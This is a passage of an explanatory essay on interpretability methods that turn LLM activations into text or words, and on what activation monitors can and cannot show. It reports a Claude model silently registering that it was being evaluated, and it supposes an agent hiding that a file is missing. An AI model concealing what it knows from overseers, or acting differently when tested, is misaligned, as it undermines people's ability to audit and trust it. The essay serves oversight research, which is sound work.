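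### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't require anyone to name a variable. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
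3. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, the descriptions showed a Claude model registering that it was being evaluated, which a reader of its answers would miss.

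The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. The same commentary notes that descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the method reads, so auditors need other evidence before relying on them. It also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy the reader, which would make the method less useful for audits.

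The copy that writes the description can also make inferences, which further complicates recovering unqueried facts. If an activation contains both "the keys are in the coat" and "the coat is at the cleaner", the copy might write that the keys are at the cleaner even if the original model never combined the two. That would still be useful to Maya, but it would be misleading evidence of what the original model had inferred.

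A simpler tool, the J++ lens, reads out individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present it in *Circuits Updates* (2026), in work they describe as preliminary. The lens uses one fixed linear map for each layer to show the concepts a model represents there. It revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, partly because it filters out spurious words. But a list of words such as "keys" and "cleaner" might not show how the model connects them.

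According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic is investing in such tools because its developers worry that written reasoning will become less informative as models do more of the work internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

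### When a monitor finds nothing

If a monitor finds the keys' location in the activations and the answer doesn't mention it, that is a good reason to alert someone. If it finds nothing, we learn much less. The monitor may have missed the fact, or the model may never have worked it out, in which case even a perfect monitor would find nothing. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, making a similar point about misalignment. He is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

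A monitor that reads activations accurately would also detect many facts that don't belong in the answer, such as the colour of Maya's coat. Choosing which facts to include requires knowing what she is trying to do and how each fact affects her plans.

When the text settles a fact, a second model that reads the text can work out what the first model didn't. The second reader in Shin's experiment caught every omitted finding, although its instructions told it to look for critical ones. It can't determine from the text alone whether the first model had registered the finding. A hospital that only wants to avoid missing a collapsed lung may not need to know that, but a developer who suspects that an agent is hiding the fact that a file is missing does. Reading the agent's activations could provide evidence that its report doesn't.
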